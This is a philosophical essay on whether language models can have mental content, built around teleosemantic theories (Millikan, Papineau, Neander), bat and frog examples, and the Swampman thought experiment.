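# Whether evolved bodies give minds content that learning machines lack

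## What "content" means and what machines are said to lack

In philosophy, a thought's content is what the thought is about. The belief that a trough holds water is about the trough, and the state of the trough makes it true or false. Philosophers have long tried to explain how a physical thing such as a brain can have states with content, and several well-known answers tie content to evolved, living bodies. If one of those answers is right, a machine that gets its abilities from data may lack something that animals have, however well it performs. Other philosophers and scientists hold that human minds start out close to blank and learn nearly everything. If so, a difference in origin need not lead to a difference in content. Both sides now argue about large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge quantities of text.

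Bats find drinking water mainly by echolocation, using the echoes of their own calls. A smooth horizontal surface reflects those calls like a mirror, and outdoors hardly any large surface except water is that smooth. In 2010 the biologists Greif and Siemers reported that bats of 15 species mistook smooth plates for water. According to the Max Planck Society's *Ears tuned to water* (2010), Schreiber's bats tried to drink from a plate up to a hundred times in ten minutes, and bats that landed on a plate by accident took off and tried again. Young bats that had never encountered a pond or river also tried to drink at their first contact with a plate, so the response is inborn. For *Sensory Ecology of Water Detection by Bats* (2012), Russo, Cistrone and Jones tested bats outdoors by covering cattle troughs in the Italian Apennines with Perspex, a clear plastic sheet, and leaving water open alongside.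 They counted 1,484 attempts by 299 bats to drink from the plastic. The average bat tried 5.4 times before it gave up or moved to the open water.

A language model can correctly write that water expands as it freezes, that ice therefore floats, and that bats mistake Perspex for a pond. But a model trained only on text has no thirst and no mouth, and its only contact with water is through what people have written about it. Is anything inside the model about water, or only about the word "water"?

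### Content, error and interpretation

The content of a mental state determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. A belief can be true or false, a memory accurate or inaccurate, and a desire satisfied or unsatisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has the particular content it does.

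Misrepresentation occurs when a state's content does not fit the facts. The bat over the Perspex is an example, provided that its state is about water. Many philosophers treat the capacity for error as a test of genuine representation, and it is a test that simple theories have difficulty passing. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it. In the encyclopedia's example, a small fox causes a woman named Joan to believe that a cat is there. Because the fox caused her belief, the theory implies that she believes there is a cat or a small fox, and she is right. By the same reasoning, the bat's state is about water or plastic, and none of the 1,484 attempts involved a mistake about the surface. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. One popular solution appeals to a state's biological function, or what it is for.

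A stop sign means "stop" because drivers and traffic authorities take it to mean that. Its content is derived, since it depends on interpretation. Original content does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The bat's state, for example, steers the bat towards a drink whether or not a zoologist interprets it. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) draws the same contrast between a person's thoughts and the workings of a pocket calculator, which it describes as meaningless to the calculator itself.

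Content can be original even when it is learned from others. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post on their paper of the same name, that people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. A student's thoughts about quarks depend entirely on other people's work, but they are about quarks without anyone having to interpret them that way.

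Sceptics about language models doubt that the models have original content, but they seldom deny that the models' sentences mean something to readers. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the meaning of words depends on a language that already exists, so a model's output could be meaningful even if the model had no mental content. A printed railway timetable is likewise meaningful without having a mind.

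### Two neighbouring questions

Having content requires less than understanding does. A brain region that processes information about motion may well have states about motion, but nobody would say the region understands motion. In the first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some internal states of language models can be about the world, but they explicitly take no position on whether the models understand anything.

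Consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be in a state, is a third question. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend one of the most generous published views of machine minds, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, but they leave consciousness out of it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes their position as neutral on consciousness. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but they treat representation as an open question, to be settled partly by experiment. An answer about content therefore doesn't settle either of the other two questions.

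Some writers reject this separation. Millière and Buckner mention the neuroscientist John Krakauer, who reserves the word "representation" for states involved in conscious, deliberate activities such as planning and imagining. The word can be used that way, but it would then probably exclude a frog's fly-detector, the standard example of a simple representation.

### How training, evolution and learning shape a system

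A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called a weight, and these weights are the network's parameters. During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The prediction error is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example.

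This stage, which engineers call pre-training, may use trillions of words. It produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters using sample conversations, answers that people have ranked, or tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing code that passes tests.

Evolution changes a population over many generations, while learning changes one animal within its lifetime. Bats whose inherited wiring led them to water presumably left more offspring than bats whose wiring did not, though no individual bat had to change. Russo and colleagues suggest that the bats at the troughs did learn, as their failed attempts eventually influenced them more than the echoes did. The laboratory bats persisted longer, perhaps because they had no familiar pond to go to instead.

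Training partly resembles both evolution and learning. Pre-training is like evolution in that it fixes most of what the system brings to its first encounter with a user. It is like learning in that it changes a single system in response to its own errors, without a population of rivals. But people choose the data and define success, which they don't do in evolution or most animal learning. The penalties for failure also differ, since a bat that cannot find water dies, while a network with a large error gets another small adjustment.

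How a system was trained or evolved does not by itself show what it does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model was trained to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all it does. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever helped bats reproduce, but a bat at a trough is looking for water, not trying to reproduce.

### The common form of the argument

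Most arguments that machines lack content have the same skeleton:

1. Content requires X.
2. Evolved bodies have X.
3. Learning machines lack X.
4. So learning machines lack content.

Cappelen and Dever call such arguments "Games of Lacks" and go through eight of them; semantic grounding, embodiment, intrinsic intentionality (their term for original content) and wellbeing are among the things that ChatGPT supposedly lacks. Six candidates for X have the most to do with evolved bodies:

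- a selection history, meaning a past process that kept a state because of what it did;
- what the philosopher John Searle called the Background, the unstated capacities and know-how on which any explicit thought relies;
- a living body with needs, for which things can go well or badly;
- sensorimotor contact, the tie between words and perception or movement, whose absence gives rise to the symbol grounding problem;
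- inborn knowledge, present without having come from experience of the thing concerned;
- the biological substrate itself, the living tissue as opposed to the program, a candidate that owes much to Searle's Chinese Room, his story of a man who follows rules for symbols he cannot read.

The form is valid, so any objection has to target the premises. The conclusion follows without line 2, but that line limits how demanding X can be. If X is so demanding that many people would lack it, then either those people have no thoughts about anything or line 1 is false. Cappelen and Dever rely on comparisons of this sort with the variety of human capacities. They reply to each argument that language models do have X, or that cognition never required it.

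Other writers dispute different lines. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that representation may require a suitable history of selection, but they deny line 3, arguing from studies of language models' inner workings that the models can meet this condition. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, dispute line 1, arguing that a body is only one way for a system's symbols to get a consistent meaning from outside. Their thesis concerns intelligence, so it bears on content only indirectly. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that what matters is referential grounding, the relation that connects an internal state to the thing in the world it is about, but maintains against them that the problem of how models could have it remains unsolved. Here the choice of X makes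 very little difference, because referential grounding is nearly the same thing as content, and the disagreement is over what produces it.

Much of the apparent progress in these arguments comes from letting X change its meaning between line 1 and line 3. For example, if "selection history" means natural selection of ancestors, a language model plainly lacks it, but line 1 is then doubtful, because even theories that base content on selection do not usually require natural selection specifically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes versions that also count learning, conditioning, cultural transmission and the selective retention of connections in a brain. If "selection history" means any of these processes, line 1 becomes more plausible, but line 3 is no longer obvious. "Embodiment" can shift in meaning in the same way, from having flesh to having some causal connection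 with the world.

The argument can also be reversed. Someone who is surer that language models represent things than that X is necessary will reject line 1. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) contains an argument of this kind, that a theory basing content solely on evolutionary history cannot easily account for the representational capacities of language models, and that this counts against the theory. A sceptic can fairly answer that those capacities are what is in dispute, so each side needs independent support for its starting point.

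### No content, different content, or content badly used

"Machines lack content" can mean that nothing inside a language model is about anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller came close to this claim in 2020. They argued, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that a model cannot learn linguistic meaning from text because its learning environment lacks the link between language and the world.

A milder conclusion is that the model has content that differs from ours. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2025 argument by Stoljar and Zhang that language models cannot think about the world outside language, which leaves open that they think about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the stranger possibility that a model may track features of the world that help it predict text or earn reward but match no human concept. Such a mismatch would not by itself show that the model lacks content. A bat's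 recognition of water has little in common with a chemist's thought about hydrogen bonds, but it would be odd to conclude that the bat's state is about nothing.

The mildest conclusion is that machines have the content but lack the background needed to use it well. A system might represent that a glass is full of water and yet not take it for granted that tipping the glass will wet the table. Mistakes like this support the mild conclusion much better than the others. Cappelen and Dever use the name "Performance–Existence Fallacy" for inferring from poor performance that no mind is at work. They point out that small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet no one doubts that they have thoughts. One whiskered bat at the Italian troughs tried to drink from the plastic 45 times, and people call that a mistake because they already take the bat's state to be about water.

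An X that supports one of these conclusions may not support another. Thirst could well affect what an animal's water-state is about, and it surely affects what the animal does with that state. But showing that a system without thirst has no content at all would take a separate argument.

### How blank is a blank slate?

People who liken human minds to learning machines often say that both begin as blank slates. The phrase covers different claims, some much bolder than others. One is that there is no inborn knowledge, meaning that nothing in a newborn mind is about the world until experience puts it there. The young bats at the plate are evidence against this claim for bats, unless an inborn response is too crude to count as knowledge. Whether the claim is true of humans is still disputed.

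The claim that machines have no inborn biases is bolder. A bias in this sense is a tendency to favour some generalisations over others. A learner without any could not choose among the many patterns that fit its finite experience. Artificial networks have biases too. The transformer, the design behind almost all language models, gets some general ones from attention, its mechanism for relating each token to the others. These biases come from engineers, not from the training text.

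The line between bias and knowledge is also not sharp. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that children must have inborn constraints specific to language, because they reliably learn the right grammar even though what they hear is compatible with many. One could describe such a constraint as knowledge about grammar or as a preference among grammars. Millière and Buckner note that language models do not directly refute this argument, because the models learn from vastly more words than any child hears, and from text and code instead of speech.

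Almost nobody holds the boldest claim, that there are no inborn drives and so nothing, including thirst, pain and company, matters to a learner before experience. Learning from success and failure requires something that makes one outcome better than another. Thirst does this for a bat over dry plastic, and a measure of error written by engineers does it for a network in training.

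## How biological function could fix what a thought is about

Selection history has a more fully developed theory behind it than most other candidates for what fixes a thought's content. The philosopher Ruth Millikan set out the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and summarized it in "Biosemantics" (1989), a paper whose title has become the usual name for her view. She starts from the fact that biology already has a notion of things going wrong, as when a heart fails to do what hearts are for. If the internal state that a bat uses to detect water is also for something, then a bat that tries to drink from Perspex could be in error in a similar sense, without anyone having to interpret it that way.

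### What a thing is for

A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, and a broken can opener is still for opening cans. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) uses such cases to argue against theories that identify a thing's function with what it can do now. On those theories a broken part no longer has its function, so nothing can malfunction. The philosopher Robert Cummins, for example, defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to the working of a larger system. By that definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, because rain keeps the soil moist. Millikan agrees that clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose, and a cloud that produces no rain has not failed at anything.

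Her own definition looks to the past. Very roughly, an item has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features it copies from them, and it exists because they did F.
2. The item is the product of a device that has F as a proper function and that normally achieves F by producing items like this one.

Hearts meet condition 1 because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this pumping helped spread the genes that build hearts. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't a function because it didn't help spread those genes. The definition is much wider than its biological examples suggest, since learned habits, customs, words and tools can have proper functions too.

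William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection, and several philosophers have used this against historical definitions of function. Millikan replies that she isn't analysing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". She compares her definition to the statement that water is H₂O, which identifies what underlies the familiar signs of water. She also accepts the awkward consequence that an exact double of a person formed by accident (philosophers call him Swampman) would have no functions.

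A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilising eggs is their function. Millikan therefore writes "Normal" with a capital N to distinguish her term from the statistical sense. The Normal way of performing a function is the way ancestors performed it when doing so helped the trait to spread or survive. Normal conditions are the conditions that explain those successes. For a sperm, they include the presence of an egg, even though this is statistically rare.

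### Producers, consumers and the condition for success

Having a function isn't enough to give something content. The heart's function is to pump blood, but a heartbeat isn't about blood, as Mann and Pain (2021) point out in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. Teleosemantics is the family of theories, including Millikan's, that derive content from functions. For Millikan, a representation also needs a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it to guide what it does. These two systems cooperate, and natural selection or learning has fitted them to each other.

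In an example of Millikan's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash is the representation, and the beavers that dive are its consumers. To find its content:

1. Find what the consumers' response is for. Diving gets beavers away from danger.
2. Go back to the occasions on which diving at a splash saved beavers and so helped to keep the response going.
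3. Ask what match between splash and world explains why diving helped on those occasions.

The splashes matched danger at the place and time of the splash, so a splash at place *l* and time *t* has the content "danger at *l* at *t*". If there is no danger, the other beavers waste their energy and the splash is false.

More generally, a representation's content is the condition that must hold for its consumer to do its job in the Normal way. The qualification "in the Normal way" is needed because consumers can also succeed by luck. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, believing there is water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool halfway there and gets its drink even though its belief was false.

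The formula also deals with the disjunction problem, because it takes no account of how often the wrong things cause a representation. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they respond by running up trees, looking up or looking down. Papineau supposes, without claiming it is true of real vervets, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. An unnecessary glance at the sky does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal, so evolution could well favour monkeys that react this readily. The call would still mean "eagle", since looking up only ever helped when an eagle was there.

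The same goes for the bats at the cattle troughs. Their response presumably spread because it led bats to try to drink, which helped them only when the surface was water. On Millikan's theory, the state is therefore about water, and every attempt to drink from the Perspex was a mistake.

### A dance that no bee has danced before

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance, and other bees then fly out to look for the food. The length and direction of the waggling run vary from dance to dance, and the other bees' flights vary with them. The dances therefore don't each need a separate explanation. A single mapping rule covers all of them:

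f(direction of run, length of run) = (direction of nectar, distance of nectar)

When the dance changes, so does the place where the nectar has to be for the flight to succeed. Suppose each second of waggling stands for one kilometre, and a bee waggles for 1.37 seconds, in a combination of length and direction that no bee has ever used. Natural selection cannot have favoured this dance, because it has never occurred. But the mechanism that produces dances has a long history, and its function is to get bees to nectar by producing dances that fit the rule. By condition 2, the new dance inherits from that mechanism the function of sending bees to one particular spot. Millikan calls this a derived proper function. The dance's content is that there is nectar 1.37 kilometres away in the direction given, and it is false if the dancer has misjudged the distance.

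The mechanism that colours an octopus's skin, for example, has the direct function of producing camouflage. When the octopus settles on an unfamiliar seabed, the pattern produced has the derived function of hiding that octopus there, even if no octopus has worn the pattern before. Tools can inherit functions from people. Jacob (2015), in *Millikan’s Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, describes a screwdriver whose user means to drive a certain screw into a certain piece of wood. Driving that screw becomes a derived function of the screwdriver, in addition to the general function of screwdrivers.

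The theory needs derived functions even more for people than for bees, because most human thoughts are new in some respect. If only states with ancestors of their own had content, nearly all human thoughts would have none.

### What does the frog's detector represent?

When a small, dark object moves across a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system sends a signal and its tongue shoots out. Usually the frog catches an insect, but it also snaps at inedible pellets that experimenters flick past. Philosophers who accept these facts have argued for decades over what the signal represents.

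Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents frog food. The signal's consumer is the system that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. Whenever that system fed the frog's ancestors, the signal coincided with something nourishing in the right place. Light reflected from the fly also reached the frog's eye each time, but the light did not provide the nourishment.

Critics reply that a successful meal also depended on other conditions, such as oxygen in the air, so perhaps the signal also means that there is enough oxygen. Some interpreters answer for Millikan that only conditions specific to the signal count, and oxygen is there whether or not the detector fires. Infected flies and nearby crows are harder to deal with. A strike helped the frog only if neither was present, so the content threatens to become "food that is not infected, with no crow about", with endless further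 conditions. Millikan answers that the visual system receives nothing that carries information about infections or crows, so it cannot have the function of producing signals that match such conditions. This gives the producer a larger role in determining content than it seems to have in her early work, where content appears to depend almost entirely on the consumer.

David Papineau developed his own version at about the same time as Millikan, starting with desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, whether over generations or through reward within one life. A belief's content is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires that prompted them. If a hungry person goes to the fridge for food, the belief they act on is true if there is food in the fridge. But people act on several beliefs at once, and this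 person must also be right about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs and works out the individual contents by comparing sets. Even then, true beliefs don't guarantee success, because it also depends on gravity and other conditions about which the person may have no beliefs.

Frogs probably have no desires in this sense. One channel of visual information controls a frog's prey-catching, another steers it around obstacles and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can remove one ability and spare the others, and there is no sign of a central system that weighs goals. Papineau therefore turns to specific functions, an idea he takes from the philosopher Karen Neander. The heart and lungs both help to circulate oxygen, but the heart's specific function is to pump, which it may still do if the lungs fail. Similarly,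 the specific function of the prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, while other parts swallow and digest them. The system's signal therefore means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

Neander reached a different answer. In her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and natural selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. The light at the frog's eye would also count as content under this definition, since the system evolved to respond to that too. But Neander counts only the object, because the system responds to the light in order to respond to the object, and not the other way round.

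An edible pellet, say a scrap of meat on a thread, brings out a difference between Millikan and Papineau that the inedible one hides.

| | What the signal represents | Inedible pellet | Pellet of meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | error | correct |
| Papineau | a flying insect | error | error |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct |

Neander's theory counts the textbook case of misrepresentation as correct, which may seem strange, but it still allows for other errors. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, and these are errors because hands and legs are not small, dark and moving. She also argues that her answer fits the science of vision, in which the brain works out an object's visible surface before anything deeper about it. Papineau objects that she wrongly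 assumes unhelpful surroundings alone can't make a healthy animal's trait malfunction.

Paul Pietroski's invented animals, the kimu, have caused Millikan more trouble than the frog. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They like being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would willingly walk into a group of them to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory it represents red, which is the answer most people expect. Millikan accepts the odd result. Papineau suspects that people read too much into the story. If the kimu had all-purpose colour vision that also helped them find apples, he would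 agree that they represent red. If the state only ever keeps them away from snorf, he sees little wrong with saying that it represents safety.

That reply has some force, but the red flag is still awkward for it. "Red" would better help a psychologist predict what a kimu will do next, while "no snorf" would better explain why there are any kimu left. The frog dispute is similar, and the two sides may be partly explaining different things.

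### "Fly" or "small dark thing"

Jerry Fodor, the best-known critic of these theories, had earlier worked on one of his own. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, describes it as the view he would have held "had he not thought better of it". His objection concerns properties that always occur together. Suppose that the flies around a certain pond are all small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark moving things then get the same meals, so the history of the frog's detector fits either description of its function equally well. If people are free to choose between the descriptions, the content of the detector's signal depends on their choice, as a road sign's does, and is not original.

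But two properties that always occur together need not both explain a result. If every red pill in a hospital contained aspirin, and no other pill did, the aspirin would still be what cured headaches. Explanations by natural selection are also causal claims. The nutrients in flies, rather than their dark color, helped the frog's ancestors survive. Millikan can therefore reach a definite answer even at Fodor's pond, and so can Neander, who asks instead what caused the detector to fire.

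A harder version of the problem arises because traits usually help through a long chain of effects. In Neander's example, a population of antelopes had an altered form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground with richer pasture, which improved their health and helped them survive and breed. All of these effects contributed to the selection of the trait, so which of them is its function? Similarly, the frog's signal helps it catch, swallow and digest an insect, and eventually reproduce. Papineau asks why the signal shouldn't represent "stomach filler" or even "reproduction enhancer", and he once concluded that there was no fact of the matter.

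He has since changed his mind. He now argues that we can explain how a frog fills its stomach by dividing the work between a system that catches prey and a system that swallows it. This explanation doesn't need to mention the signal, which appears only when we break the prey-catching system itself into parts. The signal therefore belongs to that system, and its content depends on what the system is for. This argument assumes that there is one correct way to divide a frog into working parts, which is easier to believe of hearts and lungs than of "prey-catching" and "prey-swallowing" systems.

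Other defenders accept some indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in it, and Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy in the frog case to ordinary vagueness. Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, concedes that it is often unclear what selection favoured a trait for, but holds that such unclarity is "local, not holistic". This seems about right for the frog. It may be unclear whether its signal represents food or insects, but nothing in its history gives us reason to say that it represents the moon. Fodor's objection does show that "whatever selection favoured" is too loose to be a theory by itself. A theory must also specify which part of the causal history matters, and Millikan, Papineau and Neander still disagree about that.

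### Quarks and unicorns

Frogs and bees are convenient examples because food and danger obviously affect survival, but people also think about quarks, unicorns and next Tuesday. Quarks are everywhere, so a state that matched their presence would have matched at all times, and selection could not have favoured it for doing so. Unicorns never existed, so they could not have affected our ancestors' survival. The future is a similar problem for causal theories like Neander's, because future events cannot cause present thoughts. She limits her theory to perception, which avoids this problem but leaves most of thought unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks the difficulty of explaining such thoughts as the most serious objection to teleosemantics and the hardest to assess.

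Natural selection doesn't have to supply each content separately. Suppose evolution has given people a mechanism for learning to recognise faces. When a child uses it to learn her aunt's face, the resulting state has the derived function of recognising that aunt, although the aunt played no part in the mechanism's evolution. Millikan explains concepts of animal species in the same way.

A person who has some concepts can also combine them. Critics of Papineau's account of desire describe a man, John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. This desire has no history of selection. Papineau could reply that the parts of the desire get their contents from their roles in older and simpler beliefs and desires, and that John has combined them in a new way. The same explanation works for thoughts about unicorns, since anyone who can think about horses and horns has most of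 what is needed.

Thoughts about quarks are harder to explain, because "quark" isn't just a combination of everyday concepts. A defender would presumably appeal to learning and culture, saying that physicists kept the concept because experiments based on it worked, and that students then learned it from physicists. The defender would still have to show why this history makes the concept about quarks rather than about certain instrument readings. The objection reveals a large gap in teleosemantics, but rival naturalistic theories share it, since none has a clear account of how people think about quarks, democracy, or even carburettors.

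The reply also affects the comparison with machines. If most human concepts get their functions from learning and culture, a defender of the theory cannot also say that a state has content only if natural selection favoured that very state. She can say at most that evolution must play some part in how the state got its function. In Millikan's account of concepts it does, because the learning mechanisms are inborn and have evolved functions of their own.

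### Truth, or only a useful response?

Dan Hutto and Erik Myin agree with Millikan that the frog's visual system evolved to guide its tongue and that its signal is directed at things in the world. But in two books, published in 2013 and 2017, they deny that the signal has content. They argue that a state can have the function of guiding a response to a fly without having the function of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'". The Hard Problem of Content, as they call it, is to explain how anything in nature could have that second function, and they think teleosemantics cannot solve it. In their view, basic minds work without content, and contentful thought depends on social practices in which people make claims.

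They argue in part that adding a function to a correlation doesn't produce something that can be true or false. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but the rings are not true or false. Giving something the job of correlating with something else seems to add only that it can do the job badly, as a car's light sensor does when it fails to vary with the daylight.

Mann and Pain answer that Millikan builds content out of mapping rules, not correlations. A correlation is a statistical fact about how often two things go together. A mapping rule fixes what each individual signal has to match for the consumer's response to work, even if the match is rare. Tree rings have no consumer that evolved along with them, only foresters who make use of them, so there is nothing the rings are supposed to match. The frog's signal does have such a consumer. If the moving dot is a fly, the signal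 matches the world and the strike succeeds. If the dot is a shadow, the mismatch explains why the frog goes hungry. People ascribe beliefs to one another in large part to explain success by truth and failure by falsehood. Mann and Pain say that critics who think this is not enough for truth conditions ought to specify what is missing, and that most of them have not.

John Haugeland imagined a species of bird that avoids poisonous butterflies by detecting yellow. The detector also fires at an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although butterflies with that pattern are generally good to eat. According to Haugeland, one bird may malfunction compared with its flock, but in biological terms it makes no sense to say that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow. Mann and Pain reply that he never shows that his stricter standard of correctness could not itself rest on functions.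 Consumer-based theories also allow a more direct reply. If the state's job is to keep birds away from poison, it represents poison, and every bird in the species is wrong about the striped butterflies, just as most of the vervets' eagle calls could be false. But this makes the birds wrong about poison, whereas Haugeland had in mind a mistake about yellow.

Hutto and Myin say that genuine content also presents its object in a particular way. Mann and Pain illustrate this with Fred, who reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later he hears from the grocer that his own neighbour, Sam Clemens, has died, and he is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. The two beliefs are true in the same circumstances but affect him differently. Many philosophers conclude that content must include a "mode of presentation", the way a person thinks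 of something. Natural selection doesn't seem able to supply one, because if catching a fly helped the frog, it helped however the fly is described.

Mann and Pain accept that functions don't supply modes of presentation, but deny that content needs such modes. On Millikan's later theory, Fred has two separate mental files, which she calls "unicepts", for one man. One file responds to the name "Clemens" and to the neighbour's face, the other to "Twain" and *Huckleberry Finn*. The grocer's news reaches the file linked to Fred's affection. The beliefs differ in their mechanisms and effects but have the same content. Philosophers have long disagreed about cases like Fred's, and this is a respectable solution among many.

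Mann and Pain have the better argument about truth conditions. The frog's signal can be right or wrong about something outside the frog, and whether it is right or wrong explains what happens next. The remaining dispute is partly over the word "content", as Mann and Pain themselves suspect. Even if Hutto and Myin won that dispute, it would not help a sceptic about machines much, because content would then require participation in social practices, and frogs would lack it too.

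### What the theory requires

Millikan's theory requires a consumer that uses the representation, and a history of selection that fitted producer and consumer to each other. It doesn't require consciousness. Papineau argues that conscious states do represent things, but not because they are conscious. The theory doesn't require much of a mind either, since it arguably implies that every living thing has representations, including bacteria. Tyler Burge considers this a defect, because ascribing representations to bacteria adds nothing to a psychological explanation of what they do. Peter Schulte has suggested a stricter version, in which a sensory system must also be able to track a constant size, shape or colour while the stimulation at the eye changes.

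Theorists differ more over which histories count. Neander defined a body part's function as what that part did for an organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favour the genes for it. Millikan's condition 1 requires only that a thing be copied from earlier things that performed the function, and that it exist because they did so. She allows learning, as well as natural selection, to give things functions, as do Fred Dretske and Nicholas Shea. Intentions can also give things functions, as with the screwdriver, but they cannot be the source of original content because they already have content. To have original content, a learning machine would therefore need functions that don't merely reflect its engineers' intentions. The theory leaves open whether training can supply them or only evolution can.

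## Whether content depends on history: Swampman and copied networks

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. But Swampman has no parents or ancestors, and he had never met Davidson's friends before he left the swamp.

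Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) compares this case with one she published in 1984, in which stray molecules happen to form the reader's double. Both philosophers deny that the double thinks, Davidson because it has no personal past, since nobody can recognise a friend they have never met, and Millikan mainly because it has no evolutionary past. Swampman lacks both kinds of past, whereas a trained network has a past of its own and lacks only an evolutionary one.

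### The objection

Many people feel sure that Swampman would have thoughts, and critics of teleosemantics have built an argument on that reaction:

1. If teleosemantics is true, a state has content only if it owes its function, directly or through the mechanism behind it, to a history of selection.
2. Nothing in Swampman has such a history.
3. So if teleosemantics is true, none of his states has content.
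4. But some of his states do have content.
5. So teleosemantics is false.

Nearly all the dispute is about line 4. One reason to accept it is that beliefs seem to explain what Swampman does. He climbs out of the water because he sees that the bank is dry. Another reason is that if experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson had. When he sees a ripe tomato, it seems to him that something is red, and that is a state with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two replies open to those who think content depends on history. They can deny that experience depends only on the present state of the body, or they can accept that Swampman is conscious and deny that his experiences are about anything.

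Line 4 is also more convincing for some thoughts than for others. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) imagines a swamp double of himself. He finds it odd to deny that the double could represent the wetness of the water around it, but he is less sure that it could represent his wife Rose, whom it has never met.

### Accepting that Swampman does not think

Millikan has two arguments for rejecting line 4. The first concerns what makes people a single kind of thing. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their genes from a common stock and similar pressures keep them alike. Psychologists can generalise about people for the same reason. Swampman resembles Davidson, so facts about one are a guide to the other, but only coincidence connects Swampman with the rest of us. He belongs to no species, so he isn't quick or slow for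 his kind, and his organs aren't working well or badly. Millikan says that making good cannibal soup would be as much his brain's function as thinking. She concludes that if there is no correct way for him to use his brain, he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think at all.

In her second argument, she asks what could make one of Swampman's thoughts a thought about Davidson's wife. Being disposed to have the thought when he sees her isn't enough, because he would also have it on seeing a convincing lookalike, and he wouldn't have it if she wore a good enough disguise. If he takes her sister Elise for her, we need some way to say which encounters set the standard before we can call this a mistake. "Normal conditions" would set it for Davidson, because years of contact with particular people and places tuned his powers of recognition, but Swampman has no such history.

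The first argument is weaker. It may show that human psychology doesn't cover Swampman, but human psychology doesn't cover intelligent aliens either, and they might still think. The second is a serious challenge to anyone who denies that content depends on history. Even so, it may show only that Swampman's thoughts are less definite than Davidson's. It's much easier to believe that nothing determines which woman he has in mind than that nothing determines whether he thinks the bank is dry.

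### Treating the theory as a discovery

Millikan's comparison with water and H₂O suggests another answer to the objection. Imagining a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O. Millikan and Neander think research can likewise show that a history of selection is part of what thought is. If so, Swampman would have no thoughts, even though he would pass the everyday tests for having them.

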